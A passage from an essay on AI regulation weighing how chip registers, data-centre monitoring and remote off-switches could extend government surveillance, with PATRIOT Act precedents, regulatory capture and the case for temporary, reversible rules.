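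Many of the measures also increase governments' power to watch people and companies. A chip register records who owns computing power, a data-centre monitor can reveal trade secrets if misused, and a remote off-switch would let officials shut down a business. The June order against Anthropic, which cut off American customers based on one partner's report, shows how broadly a government may use a power it already has. The Institute for Progress also wants intelligence agencies to help AI companies find spies, including through physical surveillance and closer monitoring of the companies' computer systems.

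Governments tend to extend powers acquired for one purpose to others. Supporters of the PATRIOT Act defended its power to search homes without immediate notice as a tool against terrorism. In fiscal year 2013, investigators made more than 11,000 requests to delay notice of a search, of which about 50 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. The danger is greater with a chip off-switch, because whoever controls it can stop thousands of machines at once. Requiring a court order, or the approval of several governments, would reduce the risk but slow the response to a real emergency.

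Early rules can also be hard to remove. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so a licensing system may protect the companies it is meant to control, and they will then defend it. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that liability for faulty products would be extended.

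Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to these rules too. A permanent law is irreversible, so uncertainty about AI is a good reason to keep the choice open by passing temporary rules, or by building features that stay switched off until legislators approve their use. It is a much weaker reason to put off research, drafting or small tests, which a government can stop at any time. But temporary rules can become permanent. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 PATRIOT Act powers it had set to expire.
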